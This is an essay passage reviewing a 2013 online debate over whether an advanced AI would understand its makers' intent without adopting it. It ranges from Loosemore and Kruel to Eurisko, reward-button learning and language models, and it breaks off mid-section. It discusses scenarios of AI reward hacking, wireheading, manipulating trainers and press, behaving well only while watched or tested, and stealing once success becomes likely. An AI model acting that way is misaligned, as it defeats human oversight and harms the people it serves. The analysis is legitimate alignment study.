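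That reply seems correct. Every program follows its code, but that doesn't mean every program has a stable goal, or anything we would naturally call a goal. MIRI must also assume that advanced AI will be something like an expected-utility maximizer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, treats this as a matter of degree. Exact utility maximization takes too much computation, so any real system with goals can only approximate it. A thermostat is at one end of the scale, and much further along is a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. AI Impacts suggests that humans may not be very far along this scale but are already similar enough to maximizers to be alarming. So a machine can be dangerous without perfectly fitting Loosemore's logical design, though how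 stable its goals are will depend on how it is built.

### Would many soft constraints be safer?

Loosemore's alternative to the logical AI is a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", a network of many simple units connected by weak constraints. Most of the units don't stand for anything in particular. Each unit keeps adjusting its state to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can, and the system's thoughts and decisions emerge when the network settles. Its motivation works the same way, so no single line of code contains the goal. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, whereas he counts the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm relaxation intelligences.

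An example shows why this might be safer. A machine with four constraints evaluates the two plans from earlier, the drip (A) and the program of medicine, leisure and good company (B). The weights are invented, and each entry is the penalty for how far a plan violates a constraint.

| Constraint | Weight | Penalty for plan A | Penalty for plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people as much pleasure as possible | 5 | 0 | 2 |
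| Act only with their consent | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Don't use force | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leave them with varied lives | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | 2 |

A machine that minimizes the penalty chooses B. If the programmers forget the constraint on force, A's penalty falls to 7, but the machine still chooses B. They can leave out any two of the last three constraints without changing the result. A machine with the single goal of pleasure has no such protection, so Loosemore is right that spreading a goal over many overlapping constraints can make it much less fragile.

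If all three are missing, though, A has a penalty of 0 and the machine chooses the drip. Soft constraints don't help when none of them refers to what people want. Several constraints may also fail together because their errors have a common cause. Suppose the machine's learned concept of "consent" includes agreement it obtained by altering someone's brain. Its concept of force may then be wrong too, since it classifies nothing consensual as force. An ordinary utility function can also include all four constraints. In this simplified case, choosing the lowest penalty is the same as choosing the highest utility, so the machine is safer because of what its constraints are about and how many it has.

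People are not entirely reassuring examples either. All seven billion of them combine a vast number of soft constraints, and many have understood perfectly well what others wanted and ignored it.

Loosemore's critics in 2015 also asked what such an AI's terminal goal would be. He suggested, somewhat reluctantly, a long, vague and generous statement about friendliness that warned against going to extremes. One reply was that this came close to telling the AI to "do it right". Loosemore preferred to drop the special status of terminal goals and rely on a mass of contextual constraints. His proposal that the AI check with its programmers raises a similar question about what that constraint would require.

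Yudkowsky had argued that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult them would do this before consulting them. The answer depends on how the programmers write the rule. If their satisfaction is a quantity to increase, and honest work would bring it to 70 while rewiring would bring it to 100, the AI would choose rewiring. If the rule forbids every action they haven't approved in advance, rewiring needs their approval, and they will refuse. Loosemore's version is clearly better, but it still requires the programmers to decide what counts as an action, since even explaining a plan can influence their answer. If one honest explanation would win approval 30% of the time and another 95%, the programmers also have to specify which one the AI should give.

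### Thought experiments for laypeople

IEET's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, a reply to Loosemore, granted that many of the standard thought experiments are misleading and give a highly unrealistic picture of what might happen. It defended them as answers to laypeople who suggest that an AI could simply obey Asimov's laws of robotics, or that morality is just a matter of making people happy. The thought experiments show them that human values are more complicated than a rule that sounds simple in English, which AI researchers should mostly know already.

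If this defense is right that the drip scenario is only a way of teaching laypeople that values are complex, the scenario isn't evidence about what an advanced AI is likely to do, and its popularity in the press shouldn't make anyone more confident of disaster. But Bensinger could replace the drip with a less lurid failure and still make his main point, that a machine may understand its makers' intent without adopting it.

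### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought a version of this objection to a much larger audience in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He accepts that intelligence is distinct from goals and that being intelligent doesn't make a machine seek power. But he finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. He considers the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret a speaker's intentions in context to be part of intelligence, rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add.

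Replying in *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that machines can balance conflicting goals, which decision theory has covered since its early days. But he argued that the goals a machine knows it should balance won't include everything people care about, and that nothing in the usual way of designing AI makes the machine care about the goals its makers left out.

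Russell's reply works against Pinker's claim about intelligence for the same reason that Bensinger's worked against Loosemore. Interpreting a speaker's intentions takes intelligence, but a con artist can do it without sharing those intentions. Pinker's argument is stronger when he adds that engineers capable of building such a machine would be unlikely to put it in charge of the world without testing it. This claim is about how engineers behave, and the history of software provides some evidence about that.

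## The objection from the record of ordinary software

Alexander Kruel, who posted in Bensinger's thread as XiXiDu, based his objection on that history. He accepted that an AI could have goals that clash catastrophically with human values. His complaint was that the way software has developed so far gives nobody a reason to expect one that understands people perfectly and ignores them. He set out the argument as a sequence with a gap in it:

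1. Present-day software is better than earlier generations at understanding and doing what people mean.
2. Future generations will be better than the present one.
3. Even better software will follow.
4. …
5. Software will be superhumanly good at understanding what people mean but "catastrophically worse than all previous generations" at doing it.

Kruel asked what would come between ordinary software and Bensinger's genie. An early route planner needs an exact address, a later version can handle a misspelled street, and a still later one interprets "the airport" as the one the driver's flight leaves from. Each version gets better both at understanding what the driver means and at doing what the driver wants. Bensinger's genie requires this pattern to break at the very end, with a system that understands almost perfectly what people mean but doesn't do what they want.

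Kruel thought AI would very likely lead to catastrophic events, and that people might be able to cause human extinction with machines much less capable than a superintelligence. He rejected only the scenario in which a machine works superbly and destroys its makers because they made a mistake.

### Doing what people want without caring

Several participants replied that no program in Kruel's sequence cared what its users wanted. One described the software of 2013 as increasingly powerful narrow tools, none of which contained anything like its users' values. He argued that no realistic series of updates would turn Google Maps into a machine that modeled its users accurately, picked them out as the people who mattered, and worked out their goals. He also found programs that tried to guess what he meant more annoying than ones with a simple interface and workings he could understand.

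Another participant pointed out that no fax machine or photocopier had ever changed an innocent word into an obscene one, as autocorrect does. Someone doubted that autocorrect did this, but someone else's phone had changed a text message to "We are terrorist." Each new function gives software a new way to go wrong, and people have to develop and test the function until it works as they want. A superhuman machine could calculate what you mean, but it could also calculate what you fear, or what would be best for you by the standards of your cat or Genghis Khan. The participant saw no reason in Kruel's argument for the machine to act on the first calculation instead of the others.

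Kruel answered that he had never needed the word "care". He argued that if he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers and a program prints one, the program does what he wants. He asked what difference caring would make.

For Fibonacci numbers, it makes none. But the program succeeds because a programmer knew what the list should look like, wrote the code and could check the output. The program didn't need to understand people. Much of the improvement Kruel describes also comes from developers, who hear complaints and change the code. Extending his trend into the future assumes that developers will still be able to tell when something is wrong and fix it.

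A related reply was that software had become better at doing what people mean without becoming better at understanding them. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, turned speech into text, matched the text to a list of question types and passed it to a web service. It did not understand the word "where"; people had already worked out that a question containing it was probably about geography. Kruel thought this reply made understanding sound all-or-nothing. He argued that speech software that transcribes 98% of his words correctly is better in this respect than software that manages 95%, and that people also get most of what they understand from other people. He asked whether general intelligence was one enormous step beyond Siri or many small ones and, if the steps were small, at what point better versions of Siri would become catastrophic.

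It is also hard to say how steep the trend is. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, write that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do, but none measures whether it does what the user means. In their example, a friend you ask to get you coffee pours a cup or buys one, and doesn't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, though you never ruled these out. If they are right, then 13 years after Kruel's comment the standard tests still didn't measure what he was extrapolating. People can judge it from experience, but mostly from requests where a misunderstanding does little harm.

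### Failing at only half the job

Kruel next argued that humans have to encode both an AI's capabilities and its goals. An AI can't deceive people unless its makers have given it an understanding of what people want, or the ability to acquire one. The scenario therefore requires programmers to succeed at making a machine intelligent but fail at making it use its intelligence as they intended, and Kruel asked how they could fail at only the second task.

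One commenter answered with the example of a program meant to calculate a ball's path using Newton's laws and move a tennis racket to hit it. When the programmers run it, the racket avoids the ball every time. The program calculates the path perfectly, but someone has inserted a wrong instruction about what to do with the result. Improving the program's physics would only help the racket avoid harder shots. The commenter said that Kruel kept confusing people's false beliefs about a program with the program's false beliefs about people.

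The example shows that one error can spoil the goal and leave the capability intact. It doesn't show that such an error would last long, because these programmers would notice it on the first serve.

Kruel also asked how an AI could become so powerful if it didn't care about avoiding mistakes like the ones autocorrect makes. Bensinger replied that these are mistakes only by the standard of what people intend. A machine whose terminal goal was to produce the output of a present-day autocorrect program would never improve on that output, however silly it looked to us.

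Still, Kruel is right that success at one task is some evidence of success at the other, because both depend on the programmers' skill. Suppose that 20 of 100 teams are careful and 80 are careless. A careful team has a 50% chance of making a capable machine and, independently, a 50% chance of getting its goal right. For a careless team, both chances are 5%. On average, a team has a 14% chance of getting the goal right. About 14 teams produce capable machines, ten of them careful and four careless, and about 37% of those machines have the right goal. Learning that a machine is capable should therefore make us considerably more confident in its goal, but in this example most capable machines still have the wrong one.

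Bensinger allowed for this kind of inference. He compared programmers with evolution, which produced human intelligence even though it "failed" with everyone who chooses not to have children. He wrote that one failure doesn't show that a designer fails at everything, though base rates might justify expecting both kinds of failure.

### Crashes and wrong answers

Kruel drew up a comparison to show how strange he found the machine his opponents feared. He granted that narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and general AI can both in principle behave as people intend. The rest of the comparison went roughly like this:

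| Question | Narrow AI | General AI, in the scenario Kruel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| When does it fail to do what people intend? | When it is broken, for instance because it manages memory incorrectly | Whenever it lacks a mathematically proven, perfect encoding of human values or a safe way to get one |
| What happens when it fails? | It crashes, freezes or halts | It works superhumanly well, but destroys everything people value |
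| What if its makers limit its resources or running time? | It stays within the limits | It always removes or bypasses them |

One critic objected to the claim that narrow programs fail by breaking down. If a spreadsheet's arithmetic is wrong in the 20th binary digit of each number, it keeps running and gives wrong answers. On a balance of $10 million, the error would be roughly $10, and the program would not flag it. Another critic thought Kruel's claim that failing software harms its own functioning was a tautology. It is one if "functioning" means doing what people intended, but if it means continuing to run, the spreadsheet is a counterexample.

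Kruel then argued that something no better than humans at preventing errors is not an existential risk. He argued that humans can't build anything better at it without becoming dramatically better at preventing errors themselves, and that they then wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe by mistake.

His critics rejected the first premise because asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous but prevent no errors. The comparison is slightly flawed, since an asteroid doesn't have to outwit anyone. A government is a better counterexample, because it makes plenty of mistakes and can still kill people who have fewer resources. The second premise is weaker than the first. Fallible people already make tools, such as spell-checkers, that detect certain kinds of error better than they do.

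### The robot student

Kruel's most vivid example began with the Robot College Student Test, a test of general intelligence proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes a machine that enrolls in a university, takes and passes the same classes as humans, and obtains a degree.

Kruel agreed that if the robot tried to kill a fellow student who was blocking its way to class, it would be following its programming, and its makers would have failed to predict what that programming would do. But he thought makers who couldn't predict this would also fail to predict behavior that harms the robot. During the fight, for example, it might mistake its own arm for the student's and break it. The robot would have to avoid many accidents to get through a day at a university, and Kruel thought not strangling classmates was no harder than taking the stairs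 instead of jumping from the fourth floor.

This would be convincing if the programmers had to anticipate every situation and write a rule for it, since they would be as likely to forget the rule about classmates as the one about stairs. But a robot that learns doesn't need a rule about stairs. If it falls and breaks a leg, it misses lectures, so its own goal gives it a reason to be more careful. This is the asymmetry behind Bensinger's remark that reality corrects beliefs but not values. On an ordinary campus, the robot would also learn that killing people leads to arrest and no degree. This supports Kruel up to a point, but the robot would leave its classmates alone only as long as it expected to be caught for killing them.

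Kruel made the same argument in general terms. To take over the world, an AI has to solve some number of problems correctly, so its makers must have succeeded that many times at making it excel at doing something stupid. He thought they were more likely to build an AI that also did other stupid things and failed.

How strong this argument is depends on whether the machine can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it faces 1,000 problems and has a 99% chance of solving each one on any attempt. With one attempt at each, its chance of solving them all is about one in 23,000. With three independent attempts at each, the chance is about 99.9%. The second calculation assumes that a failed attempt neither destroys the machine nor alerts anyone. That assumption is reasonable for a chess problem but a large one for an attempt to steal a weapon, where Kruel's case for skepticism is much stronger.

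### Early and late failures

Bensinger tried to organize the dispute by distinguishing four ways in which a project to build a Friendly superintelligence could fail:

- Early failure of intelligence: the seed AI soon stops improving or breaks down.
- Late failure of intelligence: it works until it is at or near superintelligence, then breaks down because of a wrong turn it took much earlier, which neither it nor its makers can trace.
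- Early failure of Friendliness: its behavior departs significantly from what its makers want from the outset.
- Late failure of Friendliness: it seems roughly Friendly at first, but its values go wrong, or turn out to have been wrong, as it approaches superintelligence.

He thought late failures are harder to understand because an AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion is too fast and complex for people to follow.

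The record of ordinary software consists almost entirely of early failures, in which a program crashes or does something its users dislike while it is still weak enough for someone to fix it. The record contains no late failures of Friendliness, but this isn't evidence that they are rare, since no program in 2013 was anywhere near capable enough to have one.

On Bensinger's reading, Kruel thought early failures of intelligence were so numerous that there was no point yet in thinking much about other kinds of failure. Some of Kruel's examples do concern the difficulty of building such an AI at all. Evolution produced cats without aiming at them, he wrote, but a machine told to create "qucks" would need a definition of a quck, and nobody has one. He compared telling an AI to optimize its own intelligence with asking an autonomous car for the shortest route from Gotham City to Atlantis.

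Someone replied that the programmers don't have to define intelligence, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will improve its model of the world to make more of them. But the programmers still have to give it a good way of learning from what it tries.

Bensinger wrote that it wouldn't shock him if a self-improving AI took more than 100 years to build. He was concerned with what would happen if people succeeded, which we can't learn from a long list of early failures. Those failures do affect how urgent the problem is, and someone who expected another century of them could reasonably spend the money on something else first.

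### What testers and buyers select

Kruel also denied that an AI's goals would resemble a random choice from all possible goals. He argued that AIs come out of research and development, where each new one has to understand and do what people mean better than its competitors do. If an early version tended to take unlimited action to carry out its instructions, its makers would fix it or abandon it long before it was clever enough to deceive them. For example, a travel assistant that broke into an airline's computers to get a cheaper fare would fail testing.

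A commenter in another LessWrong discussion said that a genie that does what people tell it, but not what they mean, might be easier to make, but would be less useful and sell for less. In Bensinger's thread, someone predicted that the market would select agents that "act as if they care."

The words "act as if" describe the limit of this kind of selection, because buyers reward what a product does for them while they are using it. Bensinger agreed that AIs would come from a process of development, but replied that a machine that beats its rivals at satisfying our short-term desires will not, by default, satisfy our long-term ones. He expected companies to aim at short-term goals because they had little interest in Friendliness and little skill at producing it, not because they wanted to build machines that hit people in the face with mallets. If an intelligence explosion followed, the long-term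 consequences would arrive very soon.

One participant suggested that software with a detailed model of human wants could grow out of advertising services, because that industry profits directly from predicting what users "want". Here, "want" means whatever users will click on and, ideally, buy. Competition would make such a program better at understanding people, but it wouldn't make the program care whether they were glad of the purchase a year later.

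The market may still favor a fairly safe kind of machine. People who argue that advanced AI will be dangerous often say that economic pressure will produce systems with goals. AI Impacts answers that the goal-directedness companies want may differ from the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe." A traveler wants an assistant that books the trip and stops, not one that seeks lasting power so it can keep booking trips. This gives good reason to doubt that ordinary commercial demand leads directly to Bensinger's genie, though some buyers, such as armies and investment funds, may want systems that pursue their goals more relentlessly.

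Kruel added that an unfriendly seed AI wouldn't be smart enough to hide its unfriendliness. Another participant suggested testing this with a "honeypot", a resource outside the AI that it could easily take. An AI that misunderstood its instructions would take the resource before it could work out that nobody wanted it to. The test would probably catch a naive machine, and it is easy to run. But a commenter replying to Kruel pointed out that even a machine below human level can seem friendly, even by accident. The commenter added that if appearing friendly at low levels of influence guaranteed real friendliness at high levels, elected politicians would be much better than they are.

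### The missing step

Kruel guessed that Bensinger would fill the fourth step with a sudden transition from narrow software to a seed AI capable of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that he would fully agree with Bensinger about the risks if he accepted this assumption, but he gave such a transition a negligible probability. He had also tried in blog posts to imagine concrete ways an AI could cause human extinction, including insect-sized drones and biological warfare, and each had raised many questions he couldn't answer.

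Most of the dispute depends on this premise. If the transition is sudden, the record of narrow programs is a poor guide to what comes next, and programmers may get no chance to learn from a late failure. If it is gradual, each new system resembles the last one, people stay involved, and many problems will show up while they are still small. Kruel also argued that even a seed AI would, for practical reasons, have to find out what it was supposed to do. This argument is much weaker, because it addresses only the half of the problem that Bensinger already expected the machine to solve.

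A steady rise in ability can also fill the gap. The selfish person described earlier trades with a neighbor as long as the chance of a successful robbery is below 10%. Suppose a machine with the same priorities starts with a 1% chance of success, which rises by two percentage points with each generation. It trades honestly for five generations and steals in the sixth. Although its ability grew steadily, its record would show only honest trades until the theft, with no sign that one was coming. This possibility answers Kruel's question about Siri, provided that later versions have goals of their own and plan around the people who might stop them. Ordinary software in 2013 did neither, so its record doesn't show whether later software would.

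A trend toward fewer failures is also not the same as a trend toward less harm. In this example, again with invented numbers, each generation makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one before, but people trust it with much more:

| Generation | Failures per million tasks | Average damage per failure | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

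The third generation does what customers mean far more reliably than the first, but an insurer would be right to charge more to cover it.

Kruel asked what could be a more rational way to extrapolate than following the trend line. The question is fair, because anyone who predicts a break in a long trend should explain what would cause it. Software has continued to improve since 2013, which supports his first three steps. But this trend has depended on people who could see what a program had done, object to it and replace it, and it is only as reliable as their ability to do so. In the table, they would have two generations of rising damage as a warning. With the machine that steals in the sixth generation, they would have no warning from its conduct and would need another way to find out what it was trying to do.

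## The objection that training would reward the intended reading

One commenter in Bensinger's thread thought people could rely on a machine's goals if they had taught it from the start. Bensinger writes about programmers who put a goal into code, but this commenter had in mind a machine that learns language from people who reward good answers and penalize bad ones. These teachers would naturally reward the machine for taking instructions the way they meant them, long before anyone could call it intelligent.

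The commenter's example was a request to knit a sweater. Someone who took it literally could knit a tiny one to save yarn, since nobody specified a size, but the person who asked would be annoyed because they expected something they could wear. A machine that makes this mistake would fail at simple tasks like knitting long before anyone asked it to make humanity happy. The commenter thought it would barely be fit for a clerk's job, and that its makers would scrap it well before it became a superintelligence.

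Training would also give the machine cautious habits. If someone told it to build a house, it would first draw a plan and show it to them, even if they hadn't asked for one, because its trainers had never rewarded surprises. If someone told it to make humans happy, it would first ask what they meant, then show them plans and ask permission for any step it expected people to dislike.

This is a better argument than pointing to the record of ordinary software, because training could connect what a machine knows about people to what it does. Bensinger said that programmers would have to code that connection, and that it is hard to reward a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. But trainers don't have to solve any dilemmas to reward a machine for knitting sweaters that fit. A machine that had learned to do what people meant in thousands of ordinary cases might go on doing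 it in difficult ones.

One participant asked why the AI would learn all this before it began improving itself, since rewriting code takes different skills from understanding people. The commenter replied that people would first build an AI that understood language, because that was what they wanted. The commenter added that it would probably run on expensive specialized hardware with no room to expand, and that the most promising learning methods gave a program no access to its own source code. These were reasonable guesses in 2013, but the argument depends on them, because a machine that began improving itself first would not have had that training.

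### Two lessons that look the same

In another reply, the young AI would indeed be polite, because it would have learned to avoid whatever makes its humans type "Bad AI!" While it was weak, it could avoid that message only by asking them what they wanted. Once it was more powerful, it could also avoid the message by stopping them from typing.

The same training could therefore teach either of two rules:

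| Situation | Rule: do what people want | Rule: avoid their disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for a sweater | Knits one that fits | Knits one that fits |
| The size is unclear | Asks | Asks |
| It could save yarn in a way people would hate | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| It could do so and also prevent complaints | Doesn't | Does |

Good behavior in the first three rows doesn't reveal which rule the trainers have taught, even after 10,000 sweaters, just as it doesn't distinguish a machine that values people's approval from one that merely needs it. The trainers need lessons like the one in the last row, but they can only stage them, because a machine that could really prevent complaints could also prevent the penalty. If the machine recognizes that a lesson is staged, it will behave well under either rule.

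Real trainers also make mistakes, and their mistakes favor the wrong rule. If they fail to notice a hole in 100 of the 10,000 sweaters, a machine that avoids disapproval loses nothing by leaving those holes. A machine that does what people want spends time mending them and gets no credit. This doesn't prove that training would produce the first machine, since a learning method might favor the better rule for other reasons.

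Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his opening comment on the post. He worried that many flawed designs seem to work while an AI is below human level. In his example, people press a reward button whenever the AI does something moral, and this works fairly well as long as the AI can't outwit them. As it approaches human ability, it acquires a motive to claim that the button has made it moral, as their theory predicted. Once it is superintelligent, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. The middle stage is a particular problem for the sweater argument, because the AI would give the same assurances whether the training had succeeded or failed.

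The last stage is less certain. The sweater commenter thought an AI that only wanted its button pressed would find it simpler to put the button on a spaceship and leave, since nobody would bother to chase it. Others answered that people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could take the button away, and that more matter and energy would allow more presses. Someone else suggested that the AI could skip the button and alter the memory that records its reward, and then the counter that adds the rewards up. It might collect the equivalent of an eternity of reward in an instant. It would then be useless, because it would have no reason to do anything more, including protecting itself or gathering more matter and energy.

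### Asking for approval

Even an AI that sincerely wants to do what people mean will ask only about readings it has thought of. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a later page on AIs that carry out limited tasks, counts such questions as an advantage, subject to the same condition.

The sweater commenter also expected the trained AI to find "make humans happy" inconsistent and do nothing until someone gave it precise orders. That would be safe, but people would have to work out for themselves which orders to give.

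Another participant proposed making the AI publish a forecast of what would happen next and penalizing it if a third party found that events had turned out differently. People could also veto its plans. Bensinger had objected that an earlier wording of the proposal would penalize the AI only for deceiving itself. The published forecast is an improvement because the AI would now be penalized for lying about the results. But it could still omit anything the third party was unlikely to check, or influence the third party's judgment.

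Near the end of the thread, someone suggested an AI that weighs its actions by what society likes, approves of and consents to, and that tries to preserve the meaning of the rewards people give it. A critic replied with a series of loopholes resembling Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. If the AI may not press the "society liked this" button itself, it can build a machine to press it. If its makers forbid that, it can stimulate a person's brain to make them press it. If they forbid that too, it can put people near a machine that offers them paradise and let them in only after they press the button. An AI that judged its actions by favorable news reports would manipulate its press coverage.

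The proposal was meant to exclude all of these, since none of them preserves what approval means. The critic answered that nobody knew how to code that condition. Bensinger also rejected smiles and statements of approval as guides for an AI, because a superintelligence could take control of them. His opponent asked why humans don't do the same.

Some humans stimulate their brain's reward system directly by taking drugs. But most people would refuse a dopamine drip, although rewards in the brain have shaped their desires since birth. Another commenter saw this as evidence that a reward system can produce complex goals that have nothing to do with maximizing the reward. If training worked this way in an AI, and the AI protected its goals from change, the goals it learned early might last.

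### Primes or the reward signal

Two participants discussed this possibility in more technical detail, using the example of a robot arm that writes numbers on a blackboard. Whenever the robot writes a prime, an operator presses a button that sends it a reward. The question is whether the robot comes to value primes or the reward.

The answer depends on a distinction between two parts of the robot. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the robot after each reward. It has no picture of the world. The learned model is what the algorithm adjusts. It includes the robot's picture of the arm, the chalk and the board, along with a forecast of the reward for each action. The robot takes the action with the highest forecast. A simple learning algorithm corrects each forecast like this:

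new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual reward − old forecast),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the robot learns.

After enough training, the forecast amounts to a check for new primes on the board. One participant argued that the robot would then be trying to write primes. The check doesn't refer to the button, so pressing the button scores nothing. If the robot could look far enough ahead, it would avoid the button, because the resulting reward would change its model so that it wrote fewer primes later. It might even write "please stick to the primes" on the board for its operator.

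The other participant pointed out that the learning algorithm is still running. If something knocks the arm into the button, the robot gets a reward and its forecast for pressing the button goes up. Suppose each prime earns a reward of 1, the arm can hold the button down long enough to earn 10, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first accident raises the forecast for the button from 0 to 1, the same as for a prime. The second raises it to 1.9, and from then on the robot prefers the button.

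Without an accident, the forecast stays at 0 and the robot has no reason to try. But designers usually make learning systems explore by taking some actions at random. If one move in 100 is random and there are 1,000 possible moves, the robot will press the button about once in every 100,000 moves, or never if the button is out of reach. The second participant thought that, unless someone takes special care to prevent it, a self-improving AI would know about its button because it can edit itself, including the parts that calculate its goals.

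Each participant was right about one kind of robot. A robot that learns only by trial and error will end up at the button if it can reach it, while one that plans ahead using its learned model may predict how the button would affect its goals and stay away.

This difference determines whether early training lasts. If an advanced AI values the reward signal, everything its trainers taught it is a means of getting the signal, and it will drop those lessons when it finds a better means. If it values what the learned model checks for, Bensinger's argument that a machine keeps its goals works in the trainers' favor, because the robot will protect its interest in primes as the paperclip machine protects its goal of making paperclips.

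A robot that guards its goals will also guard any mistake in what it learned. It might have learned to accept 2, 3, 5, 7 and every number above 1 that none of them divides. This test correctly identifies primes up to 120, so an operator who trained the robot on numbers below 100 would never see an error. But the test also accepts 121, which is 11 × 11. The robot would try to keep writing 121, and the operator would have to discover the mistake while retraining was still possible.

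### The "local minimum" defense

The sweater commenter was counting on an AI of the second kind, one that sticks with what it first learned. In this view, people reject the dopamine drip because they are mistaken about what their own "reward button" is, and the mistake persists because it makes the correct idea unattractive. An AI would similarly first conclude that its reward consists in doing what humans want. It would judge every later idea by that standard, so it would immediately reject the idea of seizing the button.

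The commenter called this a local minimum. Many learning methods work by making small changes that reduce the system's error, like someone walking downhill in fog. The walker stops at the bottom of the first hollow, because every step from there leads up, even if there is a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge. Engineers usually try to avoid getting stuck like this, but the commenter thought it was what we should want here.

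Yudkowsky called this "a sheer fantasy of convenience". He recommended getting some experience programming AI, which would show how hard it is to make an algorithm learn the category you want from examples. He added that if an AI were stuck in a local minimum of its own utility that was obvious to a human, it would escape once it became smarter than that human.

His point about categories is the better of the two. It applies whether the AI values primes or the reward, and 121 is a small example of it. His point about escaping assumes that the AI's utility is the reward, which makes doing what humans want a poor solution that it would like to improve on. If its utility is to do what humans want, it isn't stuck and has no reason to look for a way to the button.

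The commenter, who had programmed AI, replied that an AI might know it was stuck and not care. Any practical AI has to ignore most possibilities because there are too many to examine, and it may rule out the far-fetched ones by giving them a low value.

But a habit of ignoring something is not very secure protection. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a later, informal essay, argues that when strong goals operate on everything in a mind, nothing lasts "unless it has to stick around." An AI that improves its search methods will probably examine possibilities it used to skip, and the button may be one of them. Its reason to preserve its goals doesn't apply to its blind spots. So the defense works only if training puts what humans want into the AI's goal, and fails if the AI has just never thought seriously about the alternative.

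One participant near the end of the thread pointed out that storing the code for a goal in permanent memory wouldn't be enough to preserve the goal, because the AI could redirect the rest of its program to a different version. Someone answered that the AI's present goal would give it a reason not to do this, but conceded that there might be a dangerous stage at which it was clever enough to build a more capable successor but not to predict what the successor would do. They doubted that this was among the most likely ways for things to go wrong. I think a trained AI might be more vulnerable at that stage than one with an explicitly written goal, because it may not know exactly what it has learned to value and so can't check that its successor values the same thing.

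The sweater commenter later described the problem with three letters. X is the intended goal of doing what humans want, Y is the literal goal of controlling the reward button, and Z is whatever an imperfect training process produces. The commenter thought that MIRI's supporters wrongly expected Y, and conceded that it's hard to predict Z without knowing the details of the training. This seems right, but it weakens the commenter's original argument, because if we can't predict Z, we can't be confident that it will be close to X.

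### What happened with Eurisko

The sweater commenter also argued that existing algorithms fail early and obviously. A critic agreed that most do, and said his own usually crashed, but he was interested in the few that succeed. He recalled a story about a military research agency that had officers and a computer program compete to design the best naval fleet on a fixed budget. The program won easily, but its overseers dismissed the result because it had solved the problem as they wrote it, without the common sense they took for granted.

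Others recognized the program as Eurisko, and one doubted that the military was involved. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), Lenat's own account of the program, describes a hobbyists' tournament for Traveller, a science fiction war game. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into rules for designing better fleets. For example, it found that ships could easily carry enough armor to protect them against energy guns, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

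Most players at the 1981 tournament brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armored ships of a single design with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about five. That left 81 against 15, and the opponent had none left after five exchanges.

Some of Eurisko's discoveries had nothing to do with naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

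The organizers were unhappy about the bizarre fleet, but they didn't dismiss it as a failure, and it won. They then changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmored ships. A commenter in Bensinger's thread claimed that Lenat stopped entering because the organizers threatened to end the contest if Eurisko won a third time. Lenat's article doesn't support this, since he was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote it. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant claims, without giving a source, that Lenat was eventually banned for violating the spirit of the game.

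Lenat also gave the program a lot of help. He went through its results every morning, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that the victory may reveal more about the game than about Eurisko, because anyone who simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. This fits with the fact that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981.

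Eurisko shows how a search for the best way to reach a stated goal can find solutions that the game's designers never imagined, and how closing one set of loopholes can open another. But Lenat wanted to win and was happy to use loopholes, so the program didn't defeat its maker's intent. It took no account of what the designers intended, but nobody had rewarded it for following their intent. If anything, the case gives the sweater argument some support, because Lenat inspected the results every day and got the kind of fleet he wanted.

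Another commenter gave a smaller example that fits Bensinger's worry better. They had used random variation and selection to improve image-conversion software. This improved performance by a third, but the software did it by ignoring one of the color channels. Adding tests for correct color wouldn't fix this unless the commenter also changed how much each part of the score counted. They could find the fault because they knew what the pictures should look like, but people would find it much harder to notice what was missing from a plan to make humanity happy.

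## What language models show about knowing and caring

When Bensinger wrote his post, nobody could test its argument on a machine that understood ordinary English. Ten years later, anyone could do so with a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text from a vast amount of human writing and then to follow instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss a moral dilemma sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Many people asked whether MIRI should admit that making AI safe was easier than it had claimed.

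In his 2023 LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that it probably should. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote long replies.

### What Barnett thought GPT-4 disproved

Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be bad at understanding people. His argument separates three achievements:

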